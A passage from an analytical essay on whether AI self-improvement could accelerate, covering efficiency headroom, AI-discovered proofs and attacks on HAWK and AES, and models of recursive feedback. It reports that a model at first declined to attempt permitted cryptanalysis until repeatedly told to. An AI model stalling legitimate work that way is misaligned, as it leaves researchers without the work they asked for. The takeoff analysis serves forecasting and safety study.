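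The writer Ramez Naam, whose argument Gwern quotes and answers, thinks designing minds may be a problem of this sort. Suppose that a design team builds an AI twice as able as the team, and that the difficulty of a design rises with the square of the ability it aims for. Naam calculates that the AI could then design a successor only 70 percent as able as itself.

That figure seems too pessimistic on Naam's own assumptions. It depends on a mind of ability 1 being just able to design its equal, but the team in the example has built something of ability 2. If the AI does twice the team's work in the same time, it can complete a design that is twice as difficult, with an ability of about 2.8. Its successors would reach 3.4, then 3.7, and approach 4 without ever passing it. Ability would keep rising, but by less each time. Naam's follow-up post, which assumes a fixed amount of computing power,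 also finds that gains shrink for nearly every kind of difficulty that rises faster than ability.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing on the blog of Princeton's centre for technology policy, found evidence of diminishing returns in chess. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, while the ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly. Felten argues that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. But whether returns appear to diminish depends on the scale. A lead of 100 rating points means a 64 percent chance of winning, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. On either scale, the programs went from losing to amateurs to beating every human.

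Gwern's main reply is that theorems about hardness usually concern finding an exact answer in the worst case. Real problems are seldom that hard, and an answer close to the best is usually good enough. People have found the shortest route through a list of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. Sometimes the problem can be made easier, as when warehouse owners paint lines on the floor so that their robots don't need to see as well as people.

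Approximation doesn't always help, and a mind looking for better methods will sometimes discover that there are none. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, reports that an internal OpenAI model settled a question about the closest vector problem, the task of finding the point in a regular many-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. The result shows that even finding a roughly nearest point is hard, when the allowed error grows with the number of dimensions. This puts a hard limit on a whole family of shortcuts, although it too concerns the worst case.

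Hardness theorems apply to both people and machines, so we cannot use them to work out how close people already are to the limit. Gwern quotes an older remark by Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem efficiently, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

### How much room AI research has left

Forecasters measure the room for improvement in AI software by training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. They express this room for improvement in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

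In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025), the research organisation Forethought estimated how much less computation the human brain needs for learning than an AI model does. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations while a person learns over a lifetime. Forethought extended the increase in training computation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and assumed that OpenAI's GPT-6, then unreleased, would need 10²⁹ operations. If one operation in GPT-6 is worth as much as one in a brain, the brain learns with 100,000 times less computation.

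The brain is unlikely to be the limit either. People spend only a small part of their lives in concentrated study, often from poor material, and their brains evolved through a blind process under biological constraints. Forethought estimates that another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement are possible beyond the brain. That brings the total to between 9 and 15, and the midpoint of 12 is a trillionfold improvement.

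The comparison with the brain is the stronger half of this estimate because brains show that efficient learning is possible, but it ignores whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. The starting figure may also be too high. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a proposal called AI 2040 puts current training runs at about 10²⁶ operations. If a run of that size produced a model with human abilities, the same method would give 6 to 12 orders of magnitude. The other half, the room for improvement beyond the brain, is a judgment about methods nobody has seen, so it assumes much of what step 2 is meant to establish.

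Software is the part of AI progress that should benefit most from thought. Forethought separately estimates that better chips could yield about two more orders of magnitude of improvement with present technology and about six near the physical limits, but those gains would require building factories.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates how fast people are using up the headroom. His best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent chance that the factor is between 2 and 50. At a factor of 10, 12 orders of magnitude of headroom would last 12 years, and at a factor of 3 they would last about 25. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to the slower pace, in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months.

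Researchers arrive at such figures either by picking a level of ability and drawing a line through the models that reached it with less and less computation, or by fitting an equation that relates ability, computation and date. Both methods are limited by a lack of public data. The central estimates that Ho collected run from about 3 to 20 times a year, but their margins of error run from 1.1 to 300. With so few models to compare, a single pair can also give an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Over a year, that rate would compound to a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, which Ho rightly rejects.

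Another problem is that some of this progress may have depended on ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which both Ho and Forethought discuss, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It reached the same score as the LSTM with 6.3 times less computation in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and with 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶.

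Forethought reports that this implies efficiency improved by a factor of about 21,400 from 2017 to 2025, as training runs grew. Had runs stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the factor would have been 155. That is 4.3 versus 2.2 orders of magnitude, so roughly half the progress needed bigger runs. These figures rest on a long extrapolation, from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³.

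If the pattern holds, an AI that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would make less progress than the headline rates imply, because it might need an enormous training run to learn whether a new design was any good. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought observes that the finding can also support the opposite conclusion. If each increase in scale opens up methods that were worthless before, the record of small runs is a poor guide to what today's large ones might allow.

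Much of the progress may have come from better training data, for which Ho thinks scale could matter less. In the clearest cases, the data comes from an existing model. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of its training computation, but somebody had to train BERT first. Collecting new data can also be slow. In a 2026 article on this objection, Forethought considers whether AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to gather. It doubts that the shortage would prevent an accelerating takeoff.

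METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In July it estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. So further improvement is still possible after a great deal of work, but it is expensive. In METR's preliminary trials, AI agents spent more than $10,000 without matching what people achieve for a similar amount.

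Ho suspects that inventions that would greatly improve efficiency without larger training runs are hard to find, and asks why nobody has found them already. He acknowledges that a data centre full of geniuses might find what people have missed.

The Transformer somewhat supports that answer. It already had a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ operations, and a 2010 graphics card could have completed a run of that size within hours, but nobody published the design until 2017. For years, anyone who thought of the design could have tested it and found a large improvement, though its full value appeared only in much bigger runs. Ho still leans towards thinking that limited computation would hold back an AI that had taken over AI research. He gives about a 15 percent chance that such an AI would improve software by five orders of magnitude in a year.

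## What AI systems have found that experts did not expect

Ho's estimate concerns methods that nobody has seen yet. Since 2025, AI systems have produced many methods and proofs that experts had looked for and failed to find, and these provide a test of the argument's first two steps. The relevant facts about each are what experts had expected, what the system found, how quickly people could see that it worked, and how large the practical gain was.

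The best-known older case is a move in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, who had predicted that he would lose at most one of the five games. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone where hardly any professional would have considered playing. The program estimated that a human would choose the move about one time in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match 4–1.

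The move was surprising because experts would not have thought of it, and the score was surprising because the program was far stronger than Lee had expected. The argument from "magic" needs both kinds of surprise, but either can occur without the other. A player might win with a move nobody had imagined and be only slightly better than the opponent, or win every game with familiar moves.

### Erdős's unit distance problem

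In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős studied how many pairs of points in a flat arrangement can lie exactly one centimetre apart. A square grid with one-centimetre spacing gives about two such pairs per point. Erdős showed that a carefully scaled grid does better, although the number of pairs per point rises extremely slowly as the grid grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. In symbols, *n* points give at most *n*^(1+o(1)) pairs, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

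Erdős believed the unit distance conjecture for decades, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts did too. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, had thought a little about the problem and says it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Another of the nine, Thomas Bloom, had put the problem on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, and believed AI would eventually make progress on a couple of the ten. That month, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described AI's new results as useful but found no world-beating breakthrough among them.

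On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model had shown that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for arbitrarily large values of *n*. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI asked to check the proof, reports that he was soon convinced. The nine mathematicians then wrote out a complete argument in a few pages.

The gain is very small for any number of points a person could draw. In the version the mathematicians wrote up, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. An ordinary square grid already gives two pairs per point, and this formula does not guarantee as many until the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, another of the nine, has since raised δ to 0.014, which lowers the threshold to roughly 3 × 10²¹ points. But the result overturned a belief about the limit as *n* grows, which is what mathematicians cared about.

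Bloom lists what a person would have needed to find the counterexample: serious time for the problem, a willingness to disprove what Erdős believed, faith in extending his grid to more complicated number systems, and a good knowledge of the theory of those systems. Sawin adds that the natural first attempt is discouraging, because replacing Erdős's number system with any single richer one gives the same bound as before and no hint that a sequence of ever richer systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of using such a sequence, but he was put off because constructions of that kind are hard to control and often fail.

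Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked for one. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

Gowers suggests measuring how far a proof lies beyond its readers by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance result, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and he guesses that the whole series is fairly short. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture of Erdős, found without AI, would have needed a longer one. On this scale, a gun is "magic" to a wolf because no series of hints would be enough. The unit distance result is at the other end, because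 experts recognised it when they saw it and could soon use it, as Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) did in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*.

### Three inputs with the same output

The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1884 and took its present form in 1939. It concerns rules that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a rule always gives different outputs for different inputs that are close enough together, then it gives different outputs for any two different inputs, however far apart they are.

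On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is a rule that turns one list of three numbers into another, and it fits in a social media post. The rule gives nearby inputs different outputs, yet it turns (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all into (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this in a few minutes. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof dated the same day.

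Finding the rule was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counts 1,299 coefficients that must all cancel to zero. The three polynomials that make up the rule have at most 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

A day after the announcement, Tao could nevertheless explain most of the example. A cubic expression that is the product of three different linear factors can be split into one linear factor and one quadratic factor in three ways, since any of the three linear factors can stand alone. These three ways correspond to the three inputs that share an output. Tao still had no geometric explanation for one step that fully satisfied him.

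It is less clear what experts had expected. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, and Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. The case is therefore good evidence that people can miss a short, checkable answer for generations, but weaker evidence that they had expected the wrong answer. The answer has no practical use so far.

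### HAWK and a shortened cipher

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a United States standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Cryptographers expected that recovering a key of the smallest size, HAWK-256, would take about 2⁶⁴ steps.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview reduced the work needed to recover the key to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less than before. This took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. People could easily check the result by running the attack and seeing whether it recovered the key.

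The size of this result is surprising, at least for the smallest keys. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break, but the designers would have to double the key size to regain the intended security, which would make the scheme much less appealing. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no working system was affected.

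The method was less surprising. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of flaw would weaken a scheme like HAWK, but had left open whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. Weaknesses also turn up regularly in candidate standards. Researchers broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic calls its findings "expected results", in the sense that reviewers examine candidates to find such weaknesses.

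Alongside its HAWK result, Anthropic published a second result on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The full cipher scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers study a seven-round version to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best known attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it remains impractical. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, judges the two results to be very different in quality.

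In the AES work, the model began with the same expectation as the experts and at first would not try, on the grounds that nothing easy was left to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new. It then found the improved attack in about a week. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

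### Proofs that a machine checked first

Until the autumn of 2026, people could follow most of what AI systems found. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture holds that when a problem has many constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find.

Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that many of his colleagues had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, but that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, never did. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who had been getting closer to a proof hurried to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours that OpenAI had the full proof.

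OpenAI released the proof with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic, so people had strong grounds to accept it on the first day. But the proof was hard to understand. Moshkovitz read it that night and found that it rested on "a completely new bizarre code" built by a strange recursive construction. She compared the paper to the work of someone on psychedelics, and had to ask an AI model to piece together basic claims scattered through the text. As far as Aaronson could tell, no human yet understood any of the proofs in the release.

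This case comes closest of these to strong uncontainability, in which people would not recognise a solution even if they saw it beforehand. A specialist shown a sketch of the construction in August, without a certificate, might well have dismissed it. With the certificate, experts could see that it worked but not why, like the medieval householder in front of the air conditioner.

But many of Moshkovitz's complaints were about bad writing, such as irrelevant citations and borrowed results with no explanation of why they applied, so the proof may be hard to read without being beyond human understanding. She thought there was a lot to learn from it, and that a proof using a more natural code might still exist. If somebody writes a clear version, the proof will be like the unit distance result, which experts missed but can follow.

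The theorem mostly rules out practical gains. It implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations if, as is usually assumed, the hardest problems of this type have no efficient solution.

OpenAI released a similar result, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on 24 November. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, one can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in at most three steps. The conjecture held that the number of steps needed on any polytope grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. It mattered because the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of limits, moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope.

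Huiberts, who works on the simplex method, recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected the polynomial Hirsch conjecture to be true and some expected it to be false, but most would not bet either way. Kalai (2026) says in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to try to prove or disprove it. Huiberts had not read the proof that the conjecture is false, but accepted the result because of its Lean certificate.

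Huiberts thinks the construction has limited practical relevance. Its smallest polytope has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to an answer she got from an AI model. Real simplex programs also use tricks that the theory leaves out, such as making small changes to the limits. Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that this trick keeps the running time reasonable.

Other results in these releases were less surprising in content. One answer settled a statement that nobody had seriously doubted, though in October Aaronson described another, about building quantum computations, as the opposite of what most of his field had expected. In November an AI proof confirmed a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009, and in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) claimed to have made a correct prediction.

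The Riemann hypothesis is a larger example. Its truth surprised few people, since Bernhard Riemann himself had called it very probable in 1859, but the date of the proof was a surprise. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner whether an AI proof was still several years away. He woke the next morning to news of one, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

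### Making AI itself cheaper

None of these proofs makes an AI more capable. The case closest to self-improvement is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then build on the best ones. The models came from Google's Gemini family, and they improved some of the programs used to train and run Gemini.

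DeepMind reported three gains from AlphaEvolve. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. It found a new way to divide up one large matrix multiplication, which made that step 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. It also sped up code for attention, a central part of a Transformer, by up to 32.5 percent.

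The second gain shows how a large improvement to one step can be a small improvement overall. If speeding up a step by 23 percent saves 1 percent of total training time, the step took up only about a twentieth of that time, and making it instantaneous would have saved about 5 percent. At Ho's estimated pace of a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, a 1 percent saving equals a little more than a day and a half of ordinary progress.

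Engineers had already worked on this code, so they presumably expected modest further gains, which AlphaEvolve delivered. People could confirm the gains by timing the code, and they could read the new scheduling rule. The savings were useful for a company of Google's size, but they involved little surprise of either kind.

AlphaEvolve's purely mathematical discovery was more unexpected. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers with 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 for tables of complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years.

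The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes *n*³ multiplications, and by 2026 people had devised methods whose work grows only as about *n*^2.37. In October that year, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it released a proof that no method can have a lower one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the true exponent was 2. He had seen no strong argument either way, and was astonished that anyone could prove a limit above 2.

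These colleagues had expected better methods than can exist. Ignoring fixed overheads, multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns would take 100 million multiplications with an exponent of 2, a billion with an exponent of 9/4, and a trillion with the school method. Training an AI consists largely of multiplying such tables, so a thousandfold saving over the school method would far exceed everything AlphaEvolve achieved. But earlier methods with low exponents have such large overheads that they save time only on tables far larger than anyone uses. The thousandfold saving is a calculation, and no one has yet timed the new method on real chips.

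A surprising method can also come before a sizeable gain. Since the 1960s, the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, has needed a number of steps proportional to *N* log *N* for a signal of *N* values. In October, OpenAI replaced log *N* with log *N* to the power of about 0.9999999999999. Ignoring overheads, this saves about three steps in every ten trillion for a signal of a million values. Anyone judging the result by its size would have thought it worthless. Seven weeks later, OpenAI had reduced the power to about one half, which cuts the number of steps for the same signal by a factor of about 4.5, again ignoring overheads. The November result came with a proof that methods of this type can do no better.

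### What the sample leaves out

These cases are the successes that somebody chose to announce. Wood points out that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has offered a wrong proof. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions to problems that had seen no major progress for at least ten years. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

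According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, Bloom's website lists around 1,000 of Erdős's problems. People had solved about 380 by September 2025, and roughly 50 more were solved in early 2026, some by humans, some by AI and some by both. So AI solved or helped solve at most roughly 8 percent of the open problems in that period, and several of the solutions were short. Later models are much stronger, but the unit distance result came from the same kind of search, in which OpenAI tried a model on a collection of Erdős problems. Someone who tries hundreds of problems will find the few where experts overlooked something.

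Experts may also have overlooked more than their reputation suggests. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed. Litt suspects that specialists often settle on a wrong belief about the answer or lack the tools of a neighbouring field. If so, part of the record reflects how people divide their attention rather than how much smarter a machine has to be to beat them. This makes little difference to a forecaster, since an overlooked method upsets a forecast regardless of why people missed it.

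Results that are easy to check are also overrepresented. Lean can confirm a proof that nobody understands, a computer can run an attack on HAWK, and a timer can measure how fast a program runs. Anthropic's researchers spent most of their later time on verification and said they were reaching the limits of their own knowledge. AI research is only partly easy to check, because small training runs can give misleading results.

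The evidence about expectations also has a weakness. Erdős stated his belief in print and HAWK's reviewers had a number in front of them, but Gowers, Aaronson and Huiberts already knew the answer when they described what people had believed. They may have remembered those beliefs as firmer or vaguer than they were.

Credit can also be hard to settle. Wood found that OpenAI's unit distance paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work, which the model must in some sense have known. A sharper dispute followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the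 University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, so there was no practical gain to measure. If Mestre's account is right, a group of experts had already found the system, so even an independent discovery by Claude would be poor evidence of a method that people could not have foreseen.

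## Whether surprises speed progress up more than they slow it down

Some of what a smarter mind discovers will be obstacles to progress. For example, OpenAI's proof of a limit on multiplying tables of numbers ruled out a faster method that many experts had expected. Unforeseen obstacles are as possible as unforeseen shortcuts, so step 3 of the argument needs a reason to expect that surprises will speed progress up more than they slow it down.

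The best reason to think surprises speed progress up more than they slow it down is that a searcher can choose among routes, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013. A driver who learns of a new road takes it if it is faster and otherwise keeps to the old one, so learning of a slower road doesn't lengthen the trip. The driver would therefore gain even if faster and slower roads were discovered equally often.

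Uncertainty can speed up progress when there is more than one way to reach a goal. Suppose two research programmes could each reach the same goal, and each is equally likely to take 5 or 15 years, for an average of 10. In three of the four equally likely combinations, at least one programme takes 5 years, so pursuing both and using whichever finishes first takes 7.5 years on average. But if the goal requires the results of both programmes, the same uncertainty raises the average to 12.5 years, because at least one programme takes 15 years in three of the four combinations.

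### One more route or one more requirement

A surprise can also be a new route to a goal. Suppose each route takes 10 years on average, the routes are independent, and their durations follow an exponential distribution. An unfinished route then has the same chance of succeeding next month however long people have worked on it, which is a reasonable rough model of a breakthrough that depends on luck. With five routes under way, the first success comes after 10/5, or 2 years, on average. An unforeseen sixth route cuts that to 10/6, or about 1.7 years.

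Now suppose the five are tasks and people must finish all of them, again working on them in parallel. On average, they finish the first after 2 years. With four left, the second takes another 10/4, or 2.5 years. The third takes 3.3 more, the fourth 5 and the last 10, for a total of 22.8 years. An unforeseen sixth task adds 1.7 years, raising the total to 24.5.

A sixth item saves four months if it is another option and adds 20 months if it is another requirement. A forecaster who knows only that the list is incomplete cannot tell which to expect.

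Even an extra route helps less than it seems to if an AI lacks the resources to pursue every route at once. Suppose the AI must divide a fixed stock of chips evenly among the routes, and each route slows down in proportion. With five routes, each takes 50 years on average, and the fastest takes an average of 10. With six, each takes 60 years on average, but the fastest still takes an average of 10. The sixth route helps only if the AI has spare chips or can tell early that this route is better than the others.

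Some parts of AI research are optional, but others have to be done. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two ways in which better AI speeds up AI research when the supply of chips and the human staff are fixed. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a chip yields on those tasks. Neither can replace the other. An efficient AI that can do only half the tasks has to wait for people to do the rest, and an inefficient AI that can do nearly all of them gets little done on each.

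Tadepalli estimates a return for capability and another for efficiency, meaning how many times each doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed one. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. If an unforeseen discovery doubled the capability return to 6.9, the efficiency return would still be 1.07. If an unforeseen obstacle cut the efficiency return by a tenth, it would fall to 0.96 and progress would eventually slow down.

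The model implies that the value of a surprise depends on where it falls. A good surprise about efficiency would count in full, so the model does not imply that surprises are bad on balance. Nobody knows the returns well enough to be sure where surprises will fall. The 95 percent intervals run from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations.

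### The paper mill and the railways

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman proposed that good surprises usually outweigh bad ones in large projects. He argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties and their own ingenuity, so they are better off not knowing what is coming. He called this the principle of the Hiding Hand. His example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, 85 percent of the bamboo that supplied it flowered and died. The managers found other sources of pulp, and the mill survived.

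In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's principle on 2,062 projects from 104 countries. The average railway cost 40 percent more than planned and attracted 34 percent fewer passengers. In 80 percent of projects, higher benefits did not make up for higher costs. Exceptions included a German light-rail line that cost 78 percent more than expected but was used 158 percent more. Hirschman had studied 11 projects, and he admitted in private that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes.

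This is good evidence about work that is mostly requirements. A company that has half built a railway can't easily switch to another route, and it has to finish every bridge and tunnel before a train can run. The evidence is weaker about ignorance itself, because some planners underestimate costs on purpose. Flyvbjerg quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, who wrote that the first budget for a civic project is "really just a down payment". Such a budget will be too low even if nothing surprising happens.

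Much of AI research allows more choice than railway building, since a researcher can abandon a failed small experiment the same day. The largest training runs are more like railways because they can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and nobody can be sure how good the model will be until the money is spent.

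### A compiler that speeds itself up

Feedback is a second reason to expect uncertainty to favour faster progress. In 2008, Yudkowsky illustrated recursion with an optimising compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own code. Ordinarily this helps only once, because the new compiler does the same work faster and running it on itself again changes nothing.

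Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compared this to a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. The friend's income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there. It would compound only if the friend kept reinvesting the payments.

Yudkowsky also considered a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every improvement it knows how to look for. A faster version can try more of them in the same time. Suppose the gain is proportional to the amount of optimising, and the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster. The second pass does 1.2 times as much optimising, which makes the compiler 24 percent faster than the original. The third does 1.24 times as much, which makes it 24.8 percent faster. With further passes, the total speedup levels off at 25 percent.

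The return factor *k* is the size of the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces, which is 0.2 in this case. The compiler's final speed, as a multiple of its original speed, is

*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying the series *S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … by *k* gives the same series without its first term. So *S* − *kS* = 1, and *S* = 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* = 0.2, this is 1.25. The formula holds only if *k* is below 1. At 1 or above, each round adds at least as much as the round before, and the gains never level off.

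Suppose a forecaster does not know *k* and thinks it equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The final speed is 1.25 if *k* is 0.2 and 5 if it is 0.8, for an average of 3.1. Using the average *k* of 0.5 would give a speed of only 2. Equal uncertainty in both directions raises the expected speed because raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 3 to the speed, while lowering it to 0.2 subtracts only 0.75.

This effect does not depend on a searcher choosing among routes, and it gives step 3 real support. However, uncertainty about *k* increases the amount of work we should expect in a given time without bringing forward the expected date of a fixed goal. A job that would take the original system 10 years would take the system, once it has levelled off, 8 years if *k* is 0.2 and 2 years if *k* is 0.8. If those two values are equally likely, the average is 5 years, which is what the forecaster would have predicted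 from a *k* of 0.5. There is also an even chance that the system ends up slower than the forecaster's simple estimate.

EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, is a real example of a low *k*. It solved problems with rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the ones for rewriting rules. It became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements to itself led to too few further improvements, and its progress stalled even with Lenat's help.

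We can estimate *k* by imagining a change in the input and asking how the output would change. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months, and he guessed that the older computers would lengthen this to 19 months and the future ones would shorten it to 17. A reader objected that engineers could not have simulated modern chips on such old machines. Yudkowsky thought they could have, by using many of the machines together.

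He then imagined that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed. After the first doubling, they would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take only 9 months and the one after that 4.5. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Yudkowsky noted that physics forbids this. The process could also stall much earlier. If ten years of thought yielded no better chip, the engineers would stop getting faster until they had done that thinking, which would take about two months at 64 times human speed. But in reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky conceded that a loop like this "can bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat.

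Economists now estimate how strong the loop is in real AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-unit rise in an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent and rising. The ratio of 9 to 15, or 0.6, is roughly comparable to *k*. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for a similar quantity once AI does all AI research.

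These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so the averaging argument fails. If *k* might be 1 or more, the formula gives no finite average, and the forecast depends entirely on whatever eventually stops the process.

### Steps that stay slow

One thing that can stop it is a step that nobody can speed up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the rule in 1967 for programs that run on many processors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people who work with AI. If a share *p* of a job goes *N* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

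1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

However large *N* becomes, this factor never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*).

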